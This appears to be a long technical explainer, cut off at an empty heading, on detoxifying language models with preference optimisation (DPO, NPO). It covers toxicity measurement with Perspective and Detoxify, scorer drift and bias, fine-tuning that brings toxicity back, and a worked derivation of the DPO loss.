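# Detoxifying language models with preference optimisation, and testing whether the toxicity returns

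## Toxic output and what detoxification is meant to achieve

Detoxifying a language model means changing it so that it produces less toxic text, meaning fewer insults, threats, slurs and sexually abusive passages. Models learn to produce such text because it is common in the web data that developers train them on. Two of the methods that researchers study, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and negative preference optimisation (NPO), train the model further to make toxic text less probable. Both can lower the toxicity of the model's output, but it is much less clear that the toxicity stays low once somebody trains the model again. Anyone approving a detoxified model needs to assess these two claims separately.

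### How a model continues text

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The same process produces both polite answers and toxic output such as death threats.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, prompted GPT-2 medium, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, with "So I'm starting to think she's full of". The five most likely next tokens were a swear word, "it", "crap", "herself" and "something". After DPO training, "it" was the most likely token and the model continued the sentence harmlessly, but the swear word had only dropped to third.

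The probability of a whole continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the three tokens of an insult have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the insult has probability 0.01. Over a hundred tokens the product becomes very small, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The log-probability of this insult is about −4.6. A log-probability of zero means certainty, and each drop of 2.3 makes the text ten times less likely.

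A language model computes probabilities from text using a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic with its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts). GPT-2 medium has 24 layers. It represents each token as a list of 1,024 numbers, called the hidden state, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. A last step converts the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

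A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether some property, such as toxicity, is present in the hidden states. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and compares the result with a threshold. For example, if a hidden state has just two numbers, the probe weights are 2 and −1, and the threshold is zero, then the state (3, 1) gives 5 and is classified as toxic, while (0, 2) gives −2 and is not. Lee and colleagues trained a probe on the last layer of GPT-2 medium, using a collection of 561,808 online comments labelled for toxicity. It classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly.

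### Why web text makes toxic continuations likely

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. The procedure does not distinguish abusive continuations from good ones, so if abuse tended to follow a certain kind of opening in that text, the model learns to continue such openings with abuse.

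The toxic share of the corpus need not be large. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used an automatic classifier on GPT-2's training corpus and classified 4.3% of documents as toxic. That is about 340,000 of roughly 8 million documents, even though OpenAI had already excluded links from a list of offensive Reddit forums.

They also cut sentences from the web in half and had several models each complete the first halves 25 times. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic completion for 48% of the non-toxic openings, and the far larger GPT-3 did so for 50%, so size had not helped. This is a strict test, because a model can fail it while most of its completions are fine. The non-toxic openings that led every model to produce toxic text tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of".

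Newer corpora still contain toxic text, and newer models still produce it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used an OpenAI model to label three million web pages. It found toxic content on 4.1% of pages in Common Crawl, a raw scrape of the web, and on 2.1% and 3.9% in C4 and FineWeb, two filtered corpora. Its definition of toxic content covers disinformation, self-harm and illegal activity as well as abuse. Six base models (models fresh from pretraining) from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families were also given 10,376 snippets from such pages to continue. Of the continuations, 26.7% were classed as harmful, rising to 76% when the snippet itself was toxic. The researchers had cut each snippet where a harmful continuation was most likely, so neither figure measures how often the models produce harmful text in everyday use.

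*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers can filter too much toxic text from training data, and that knowledge of abusive language has legitimate uses, such as moderating comments. The researchers pretrained copies of Olmo-1B, a model of about a billion parameters (weights), on a fixed amount of clean text plus varying amounts of posts from the forum 4chan, up to a quarter of the total. More 4chan data made the base model more toxic but also better at recognising toxicity, and probes could detect toxicity more accurately from its internal activations. When the researchers steered those activations away from toxicity during generation, models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan data were less toxic than models trained on none. The study covers only one small model and one very unusual forum.

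### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it to turn a base model into an assistant that follows instructions, and toxicity usually also falls. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) tested four base models and their developer-tuned versions on 2,400 prompts, many of them picked for severity, and scored the outputs with a hate-speech classifier. The share of toxic outputs fell from 6.6% to 0.6% for Google's Gemma-2-2B and from 7.8% to 4.1% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

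Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For an input $x$ and a frozen weight matrix $W$, the output becomes, in the form that *BaLoRA* (2026) gives with slightly different symbols,

$$y = Wx + BAx,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices and only they change in training. Suppose $W$ has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, hence 1,048,576 numbers. With a rank of 8, $A$ is 8 by 1,024 and $B$ is 1,024 by 8, which makes 16,384 numbers to train, one sixty-fourth as many. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 the researchers who introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021) cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000.

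$B$ usually starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. After training, the developer can add the product $BA$ into $W$. If the developer instead ships the detoxifying adapter as a separate file next to the original weights, anyone can get the toxic model back by deleting that file.

Both DPO and NPO compare the model being trained with a reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it was before detoxification. If the reference model gives an insult a log-probability of −4.6 and the trained model gives it −6.9, training has made the insult ten times less likely. Without the comparison, a low probability would not show that training had any effect, because some toxic sentences are improbable to begin with.

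Preference optimisation had several predecessors. The oldest is filtering the training data, as GPT-2's developers did by blocking some Reddit forums. In 2019 Sean Welleck and colleagues introduced unlikelihood training, originally to reduce repetitive text. It adds a penalty of $-\log(1-p)$ for each unwanted token of probability $p$, so the penalty is large when the token is likely and approaches zero as $p$ does. In 2020 Gehman and colleagues compared several remedies on GPT-2, measuring the share of non-toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic completion. Banning a list of bad words reduced it from 48% to 43%, and further pretraining on non-toxic text reduced it to 23%. Guided decoding, which leaves the weights alone and uses a classifier to adjust the hidden states during generation, reached 17%. However, it was tested with 10 completions per prompt instead of 25, which lowers the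 figure, and each completion took 14 seconds instead of 0.2. DPO, a preference optimisation method, followed in 2023.

### Three goals that papers tend to merge

"Detoxified" can mean at least three things. The weakest is suppression, which means the model produces fewer toxic outputs on ordinary prompts. Sampling continuations and scoring them is enough to check this. Durability means toxicity stays low after later training for any purpose, so checking it requires training the model again and repeating the measurement. Erasure means the features that produce toxic text are gone from the model's hidden states and weights. Probes are one way to look for these features.

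An invented model shows how much these can differ. Suppose its hidden state contains a number for hostility, and the prompt "You are such a" sets that number to 3. The final step gives the word "idiot" a score of twice the hostility, which is 6, and gives the only alternative, "help", a score of 4. To turn the scores into probabilities, the model raises $e$ to each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives "idiot" a probability of 88%.

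Now the developer detoxifies the model, and training makes only a small change, after which the model subtracts a penalty of 5 from the score of every harsh word. The score of "idiot" falls to 1 and its probability to about 5%, so the training has successfully suppressed the word. But it has erased none of the model's information about hostility. The hostility number is still 3, and a probe that classifies a text as toxic whenever that number exceeds 1.5 works exactly as well as before.

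Then a customer trains the model on its own support tickets. The tickets contain no insults, but they are full of words like "broken", "failed" and "useless", which the penalty also makes improbable. Fitting the tickets therefore reduces the penalty, say from 5 to 1. This raises the score of "idiot" back up to 5 and its probability to 73%, undoing about four fifths of the detoxification.

Lee and colleagues found that DPO reduced GPT-2 medium's mean toxicity score (a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1) from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts known to draw out extreme toxicity. But the weights had barely changed, and the internal vectors that promote toxic words were still there. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a DPO version of the same model on just ten toxic examples raised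 its score on web prompts from 0.224 to 0.357.

They argue that erasure is the way to make detoxification durable. That is plausible, since later training cannot reactivate a feature that no longer exists. But someone with enough toxic text can still teach toxicity again to a model that has lost every trace of it, and a model might resist ordinary fine-tuning even if its toxicity feature remains perfectly readable. So a developer who needs durability should test for it directly. Erasure may also make the model worse at recognising abuse if that ability uses the same features, and the Olmo-1B results are weak evidence that it does.

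### Who needs toxicity to stay low

The need for detoxification that lasts is most obvious for publishers of open weights, who cannot control what others train the weights on once they are available for download. Many leading models are released this way. IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* cites a count by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which 84 of the 150 highest-performing language models are open-weight.

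Providers of fine-tuning services are in a similar position, because they sell further training. The cloud company Crusoe launched a typical service in July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026), customers pick an open-weight model from a library, upload data, and get back tuned weights they can run anywhere. Snowflake offers both LoRA and full fine-tuning of models such as Qwen, GLM and Gemma, according to its *Cortex Training* page.

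OpenAI notified customers on 7 May 2026 that it is closing its own self-serve fine-tuning service, according to its *Deprecations* page. Under the terms quoted in a post on the company's developer forum, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base model. Some of those customers will presumably move to open-weight models.

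The experiments of Hawkins and colleagues suggest that screening uploaded training data for toxic text would not be enough to protect a provider. They took six developer-tuned models and trained LoRA adapters on Dolly, a set of 15,000 instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content, for a single pass on one modest GPU. The share of toxic outputs rose by at least 2.5 percentage points in five of the six models. Gemma-2-2B rose from 0.6% to 6.0%, close to its base model's 6.6%, and the older Gemma-2B rose from 1.1% to 8.8%, well above its base model's 5.0%. Only Llama-2-7B showed no credible change.

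The cause is unclear. The models may be forgetting their safety training or picking up habits from the new data. Forgetting alone would not explain why Gemma-2B ended up more toxic than its base model. All six models also ended between 5.8% and 8.8% despite very different starting points, which suggests that the shared dataset influenced them. The developers had used their own mixtures of tuning methods, so these numbers reflect the fragility of developer tuning in general and cannot be used to judge DPO or NPO.

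A firm that adapts a detoxified model to its own data should measure toxicity again afterwards, because it is hard to predict whether toxicity will rise or fall. Hawkins and colleagues also tested variants that other people had published on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. A customer-support version of Gemma-2B produced toxic output on 2.4% of prompts, compared with 1.1% for the model it came from, while a German-language version of Llama-3.1-8B stayed level at 4.0%. None of the variants came with published safety results, so a firm that downloaded one would have had to test it itself.

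A company that serves one fixed set of weights and lets nobody else train them may need only suppression, because outsiders can influence the model's output only through prompts, including hostile ones. It also needs durability when it updates the model, because its own fine-tuning can undo the detoxification just as a customer's can.

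## Measuring toxicity before and after training

A developer has to measure toxicity the same way at least twice to show that it has fallen, or that it has stayed low after further training. The usual method is to give the model a fixed set of prompts, generate continuations, and score them with an automatic classifier. Changing any of these steps can change the score even if the model stays the same.

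### Prompts, continuations and scorers

Most papers take their prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 prompts that Gehman and colleagues released in 2020. Each prompt is the first half of a sentence from the web, and the average length is 12 tokens. Toxic sentences are rare on the web, so they drew 25,000 sentences from each of four equal-width ranges of toxicity score. This makes the prompts much more toxic than a random sample of web text.

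Detoxification papers often use only the even harsher "challenge" subset of 1,199 prompts. It appears to come from the 1,225 prompts for which all five unmodified models in the original study produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9. Results on this subset are therefore close to a worst case. It is unclear why the subset has 26 fewer prompts.

Researchers commonly generate the continuations by sampling or by greedy decoding. Sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Gehman and colleagues used this method, generating up to 20 tokens per continuation and sampling only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. Greedy decoding always takes the single most likely token, so it produces the same continuation for a prompt every time. It takes less compute because each prompt needs only one continuation, but it can miss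 toxicity that is still fairly likely. In the "full of" example from Lee and colleagues, the swear word was still the third most likely token after DPO, so greedy decoding would never choose it, but sampling sometimes would.

The most common toxicity scorer is Perspective API, a free online service that the Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The main open alternative is Detoxify, a classifier that researchers can download and run themselves.

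Gehman and colleagues agreed with Perspective's toxicity judgements on 88 of 100 web documents, but on only 80 of 100 continuations by GPT-2. The samples are small, but they suggest that Perspective is less reliable on machine-written text, which is the kind of text it is used to score in detoxification studies.

Gehman and colleagues also treated the score as the probability that a text is toxic. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real collection of text. If a score of 0.8 means odds of four to one that a text in that balanced set is toxic, the same score in a collection where only 4% of texts are toxic means odds of one to six, or a probability of about 14%. Scores can still be useful for comparing two models, but they give a poor estimate of how many of each model's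 outputs are toxic.

### Three ways to summarise the scores

Papers reduce thousands of scores to one or two numbers, and the choice of number matters. Here are invented scores for three prompts with four continuations each:

| Prompt | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

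Mean toxicity is the average of all twelve scores, 0.40. Expected maximum toxicity is the average of each prompt's highest score, which is (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.70. The probability of toxicity is the share of prompts with at least one continuation above 0.5, which is 67% because prompts A and C qualify.

Now suppose training changes the scores for prompt C to 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Mean toxicity falls by a third, to 0.27, but the other two measures stay the same because the worst continuation for each prompt is as bad as before. The developer could truthfully report either a large improvement or none. Mean toxicity better indicates how toxic a typical output is, while the other two better indicate whether a user who keeps trying will eventually see something abusive.

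Both of those measures also rise with the number of continuations. Gehman and colleagues found that, with no prompt, GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 continuations and 0.65 over 100. If each continuation has an independent 3% chance of being toxic, the probability of seeing at least one toxic continuation is 14% with five continuations and 53% with 25. The number of continuations counted as toxic also depends on the threshold. In the table, five of the twelve continuations score above 0.5, but only two score above 0.7, another cut-off researchers use.

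### Measuring damage to the model

A developer could get toxicity close to zero by wrecking the model, so papers also report how well it still handles ordinary text.

Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text that people wrote, usually Wikipedia articles from a dataset called WikiText-2. To compute it, researchers average the log-probabilities of the tokens, reverse the sign, and raise $e$ to the result:

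$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right).$$

For three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the average log-probability is −1.54 and the perplexity is 4.6. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity is better. Lee and colleagues found that DPO raised GPT-2 medium's perplexity slightly, from 21.7 to 23.3.

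Some papers report log perplexity, omitting the final exponentiation. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, give 3.08 for the same model before DPO and 3.15 after. These convert to perplexities of 21.8 and 23.3, almost exactly the earlier figures, but unconverted they can look like the results of a far better model.

Token-overlap F1 compares the model's continuation of a Wikipedia passage with the real one. Precision is the fraction of generated tokens that appear in the real continuation, and recall is the fraction of real tokens that appear in the generated one. F1 is their harmonic mean. With a precision of 0.3 and a recall of 0.2, it is 2 × 0.3 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.24. Even a good model scores low, because there are many reasonable ways to continue a passage. GPT-2 medium scores 0.193 before preference training.

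F1 is also not very sensitive. In tests by Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, an older erasure method raised GPT-2 small's perplexity from 28.0 to 34.0 but lowered F1 only from 0.193 to 0.187. A stable F1 is therefore weak evidence that the model is unharmed.

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Models as small as GPT-2 do little better than guessing on it, so it is not useful for them. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues used it on Gemma-2B, which answered 41.8% of questions correctly before detoxification and between 41.1% and 42.3% afterwards, depending on the method. Detoxification evidently left that knowledge intact. MMLU does not test the model's writing, however, because the model only has to choose among given answers.

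None of these measures covers what the model writes after a toxic prompt, where detoxification should change its output most. A model can predict Wikipedia text as well as it did before training and still write nonsense after toxic prompts, as Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues saw with RMU, an unlearning method.

### Broken text that counts as clean

A low average toxicity score doesn't show that a model has learned to write politely, because gibberish contains no abuse and so also scores low. For example, a hypothetical model averages 0.50 on a set of prompts before training. Training breaks it on 60% of them, where it now repeats a single word and scores 0.02, while the other 40% still average 0.50. The new average is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.21, about the same as GPT-2 medium's score after DPO.

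Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, found this in practice. Knowledge editing changes a model's weights to alter its response to a particular input. The researchers edited six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, using two methods called DINM and FT-M. DINM compares the model's hidden states on safe and unsafe text to decide where to edit. FT-M fine-tunes the model on attacks paired with safe responses.

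Each attack combined a manipulative instruction with a harmful question, such as how to hack a cash machine, and the safe response was to refuse. This test covers more than abusive language. A Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, classified each response as safe or unsafe, and a separate program checked for severe repetition.

The study examined three kinds of robustness. It first tested whether the result holds when the learning rate and the number of editing steps change. At one fairly aggressive setting, tested on 50 attacks, DINM eliminated nearly all unsafe responses, but Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B produced almost nothing except repetition, such as "Car. Car. Car." Only Qwen2-7B still wrote normally. Gentler editing caused less repetition but left more unsafe responses. The researchers use the term pseudo-detoxification for replacing unsafe responses with repetition, and from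 then on they counted both as failures.

They then tested whether a model could handle several edits. They edited each model against ten attacks, one at a time, and retested all ten after each edit. Failures fell steadily only in Llama2-7B. Three models produced highly repetitive text and Ministral-8B gave more unsafe responses, apparently because the edits interfered with each other. Even Qwen2-7B got worse after more than eight edits.

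The last test covered nine languages, with 100 attacks translated into each. DINM worked consistently across languages only on Qwen2-7B, and in the other models it was especially weak in Bengali and Hindi. For most models, editing in English did not protect other languages well. The results for Qwen2-7B, which also had a human check, show how much the method matters:

| Edited in | Tested in | Unsafe before | After DINM | After FT-M |
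|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 84 | 7 | 31 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 86 | 5 | 82 |
| English | Chinese | 86 | 3 | 41 |

FT-M hardly helped when the edits were in Chinese, but editing in English halved the number of unsafe Chinese responses. Testing only in English would not have shown either result.

Two human annotators agreed with the automatic safety judgements on at least 95% of responses. But they checked only Qwen2-7B, the model that produced the least broken text, so their agreement does not show how well the automatic judge handles nonsense. The repetition detector is also deliberately conservative, so incoherent text with little repetition would still pass.

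Dong and colleagues did not test DPO or NPO, which may break models less often, but the measurement problem is the same for any method. A developer should count broken outputs separately and read a random sample of continuations of toxic prompts, including some with very low toxicity scores.

### Why scores do not transfer between papers

Lee, Yang, Mohammadi Sepahvand and their respective colleagues all measured GPT-2 medium on the 1,199 challenge prompts, and all applied DPO using the same collection of 24,576 training pairs. Their mean toxicity scores still differ:

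| Paper | Scorer | Untrained | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Perspective | 0.453 | 0.208 |
| Yang and colleagues | Detoxify | 0.545 | 0.210 |
| Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues | Perspective | 0.513 | 0.224 |

The untrained models should be identical, so the spread of 0.092 in that column must come from the measurement. Subtracting Lee and colleagues' "after" figure from Yang and colleagues' "before" figure would give a reduction of 0.337, over a third more than the 0.245 that Lee and colleagues found.

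The different scorer is an obvious explanation for the highest figure. Yang and colleagues probably didn't have a different model, because their perplexity and F1 match those of Lee and colleagues. They also used greedy decoding, which could have raised or lowered the score.

But a different scorer cannot explain why the two Perspective figures differ by 0.060. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues do not state how they generated the continuations they scored. The difference could come from the length of the continuations, from scoring the prompt along with the continuation, or from a change in Perspective itself between the two studies. Identifying the cause would require scoring the same saved text again.

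Perspective has changed before. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored all of RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The original scores dated from before September 2020. The text was the same, but the number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The most toxic band, which originally held 25,000 sentences, now held only about 5,200.

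They also rescored continuations from UDDIA, a detoxification method that other researchers had published a few months earlier. Its expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236. A researcher could easily have mistaken that drop for the effect of a better training method. On HELM, a public benchmark of 37 models, rescoring changed the toxic fraction (the share of continuations classed as toxic) of 13 models and the rank of 24. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd, where first is the least toxic.

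Changes to Perspective between 2020 and 2023 mostly lowered scores, but the later of its two figures for GPT-2 medium is higher. If those changes caused the difference, they must have raised scores on these prompts. A difference in how the researchers generated the text seems at least as likely.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the generated text with its scores and the date of scoring, and rescore all text before comparing methods. A developer who cannot get the text behind a published score should rerun the older method instead of copying the score.

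### Bias against dialects and minority groups

Rescoring with one fixed classifier makes the scores comparable, but they can still be consistently wrong. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" because they named an identity. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and describe many later examples. Perspective disproportionately flags African-American English and slurs that minority groups have reclaimed, but misses hate speech that relies on background knowledge. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Jigsaw did not document who labelled the training data or how, so outsiders cannot trace the causes of these differences.

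Switching to Detoxify does not solve this. Its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, and they warn in its documentation that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent and may be biased against vulnerable minorities. Lee and colleagues also used comments from a Jigsaw competition to train the probe that guided how they generated toxic examples for DPO. Yang and colleagues trained on those examples and scored the result with Detoxify, so their training data and their test probably shared some labelling errors.

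A toxicity scorer's constant bias would partly cancel out in a before-and-after comparison if the model kept writing the same mix of text, but detoxification can change the mix. Suppose a scorer gives harmless sentences in African-American English a toxicity score of 0.6. A model that learns to avoid the dialect will then appear less toxic, even if it insults people as often as before, and rescoring the text with the same scorer would not reveal the mistake.

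A similar problem arises when developers filter pretraining data. Google and DeepMind report having used Perspective for this, and Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Johannes Welbl and colleagues as an example. They also say, citing a 2021 paper by Albert Xu and colleagues, that such filters remove a disproportionate amount of text by or about minority groups. Models trained on the filtered data may understand those groups less well.

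A sensible check is to measure perplexity on harmless text in several dialects and about several groups of people, before and after detoxification. If perplexity rises much more on this text than on Wikipedia, the training has probably suppressed harmless language as well as abuse. Human ratings of a sample would also help, particularly from speakers of those dialects.

### The closure of Perspective

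Perspective's last day of service is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw offers no help with moving to a replacement, and it accepted new requests for access or higher quotas only until February 2026.

Nobody will be able to check published Perspective scores or score new text on the same scale. Hartmann and colleagues have released an archive of Perspective scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 public datasets. Researchers can use it to compare a new scorer with Perspective on those snippets, but not to get Perspective scores for new model continuations.

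Changing classifiers matters most when testing whether toxicity returns. Suppose a developer detoxifies a model in November 2026 and gets a score of 0.21 from Perspective, then fine-tunes it in January and gets 0.30 from Detoxify. The increase could come from the fine-tuning, the new classifier or both. To find out, the developer has to score continuations from the original, detoxified and fine-tuned models with the same classifier, which is easy only if the earlier continuations or weights still exist. Before Perspective closes, anyone with access to it can also score a set of continuations with both classifiers to see how much the scores differ.

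None of the replacements is ideal. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the company can change the underlying model without changing its name, which is how Perspective's scores drifted. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma classify text using a definition of harmful content that the user writes in a prompt, so both the model and the prompt have to stay fixed. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers with clear version numbers. A saved copy of Detoxify has the biases described above, but it will give the same text the same score next year, which is essential for a before-and-after comparison.

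## Training on pairs of toxic and non-toxic text with DPO

DPO trains a model on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two continuations, a non-toxic one to prefer and a toxic one to reject. Training raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected text. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that approach, developers train a separate reward model to predict human judgements, then train the language model to write text that the reward model scores highly. DPO skips the reward model and learns from the pairs directly.

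### Making the pairs

Much of the evidence on DPO and toxicity comes from one dataset, the 24,576 pairs that Lee and colleagues made for GPT-2 medium. They used sentences from WikiText-2 as prompts. They generated the preferred continuation of each prompt with GPT-2 medium by greedy decoding, and the rejected one by steering the same model towards toxicity with PPLM, a technique from 2019.

PPLM attaches a classifier to the model while it generates text. Here the classifier was the linear probe the researchers had trained on online comments. Before the model picks each token, PPLM adjusts the model's internal activations so that the probe will rate the text as more toxic. A penalty keeps the model's predictions close to its usual ones, which helps the text stay fluent.

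Both continuations come from the same model and follow the same prompt, so they should differ mainly in toxicity. Nobody had to write or label them. The preferred text is what GPT-2 would have generated anyway, so training doesn't need to teach it a new style.

The dataset probably covers a narrow range of abuse. The tokens most closely aligned with the probe are swear words and sexual insults, so the rejected texts are likely to contain plenty of crude abuse and little politely worded prejudice. The prompts are also narrow because they are sentences from Wikipedia, which differ from the way most real arguments start.

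Natural text covers more kinds of abuse, but it is hard to pair. Random toxic posts and random clean posts differ in topic, length and dialect as well as toxicity, and the model can learn any of those differences. For example, if most of the toxic posts are about football, training will also make the model less likely to write about football.

ParaDetox, a dataset from 2022, avoids this problem because its pairs come from crowd workers who rewrote toxic sentences politely. The workers changed very little. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) measured a similarity in meaning of 0.93 between the original and rewritten sentences, where 1 means identical. Toxicity is therefore the main difference within each pair, but very similar pairs can cause likelihood displacement, a side effect of DPO described below.

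Synthetic pairs seem the better starting point, because they are easy to produce and the contrast between the toxic and non-toxic text is controlled. Training on Wikipedia prompts also reduces toxicity on much harsher prompts from the web. Developers worried about subtler prejudice should add pairs that contain it and test for it separately.

### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the older approach. Suppose a reward $r(x,y)$ is high when $y$ is a good continuation of the prompt $x$ and low when it is toxic. The developer wants a model $\pi$ that earns a high reward without straying far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

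$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

The KL divergence measures how much $\pi$ differs from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is the average of $\log\left(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\right)$ over continuations $y$ sampled from $\pi$, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

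This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the objective is $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. Only the divergence depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the solution.

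Suppose the reference model has two possible continuations, a polite one with probability 20% and reward 1, and a toxic one with probability 80% and reward 0. With $\beta=1$, the solution multiplies the polite continuation's probability by $e$, or about 2.72, and rescaling the two probabilities to sum to 1 brings it to 40%. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference, so the polite continuation's probability rises to 65% with $\beta=0.5$ and 99.98% with $\beta=0.1$.

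A developer can't use this formula directly, because computing $Z(x)$ means adding up every possible continuation. But the formula can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the two models:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

DPO then uses the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which a judge prefers $y_+$ to $y_-$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_+)-r(x,y_-))$. Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The two texts in a pair must share a prompt so that they have the same $Z(x)$, which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

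Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss for one pair:

$$L=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-|x)}\right].$$

The scaled margin $m$ measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred text relative to the toxic one. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

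### One pair, before and after

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred text a log-probability of −40 and the toxic text −35, so the toxic text is about 148 times as likely. The model being trained is identical to the reference model at the start, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693.

After some training with $\beta=0.1$, the log-probability of the preferred text has risen by 2 to −38, and that of the toxic text has fallen by 10 to −45. The margin is therefore 0.1 × (2 + 10) = 1.2, and the loss has fallen to 0.263.

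The gradient shows how the loss changes the weights:

$$\nabla L=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_+|x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_-|x)\right].$$

The term in brackets is the direction that raises the probability of the preferred text and lowers that of the toxic text. The factor in front, $\beta\sigma(-m)$, scales the update. It starts at 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. At a margin of 1.2 it is 0.1 × 0.231, or about 0.023, less than half its starting value. At a margin of 5 it would be 0.0007, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost no further influence.

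With $\beta=0.5$, the push would start at 0.25, five times as strong. But the same change in log-probabilities would give a margin of 6, and the push would have dropped to about 0.001. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the model closer to the reference, because the push on each pair fades after a smaller change in log-probabilities.

The non-toxic text is always the preferred one in Lee and colleagues' data, so a bigger margin always lowers the loss a little and the gradient never quite reaches zero. The developer therefore has to decide when to stop training. Lee and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and batches of four pairs, and stopped when the loss on held-out pairs no longer improved. This took only about 6,000 pairs, or 1,500 updates.

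A low loss doesn't guarantee that the toxic text has become rare. Suppose a short insult starts with a log-probability of −1, which is a 37% chance, and training lowers it to −3. If the preferred text rises from −40 to −30, the margin is 1.2 and the loss is 0.263, but the model still writes the insult 5% of the time.

The DPO loss depends only on four log-probabilities, two from the model being trained and two from the reference model. It has no term for the model's hidden states. A model that has lost its toxic features and one that still has them but doesn't use them will have the same loss if they give the same log-probabilities, so DPO provides no direct incentive to erase those features.

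### How far toxicity falls

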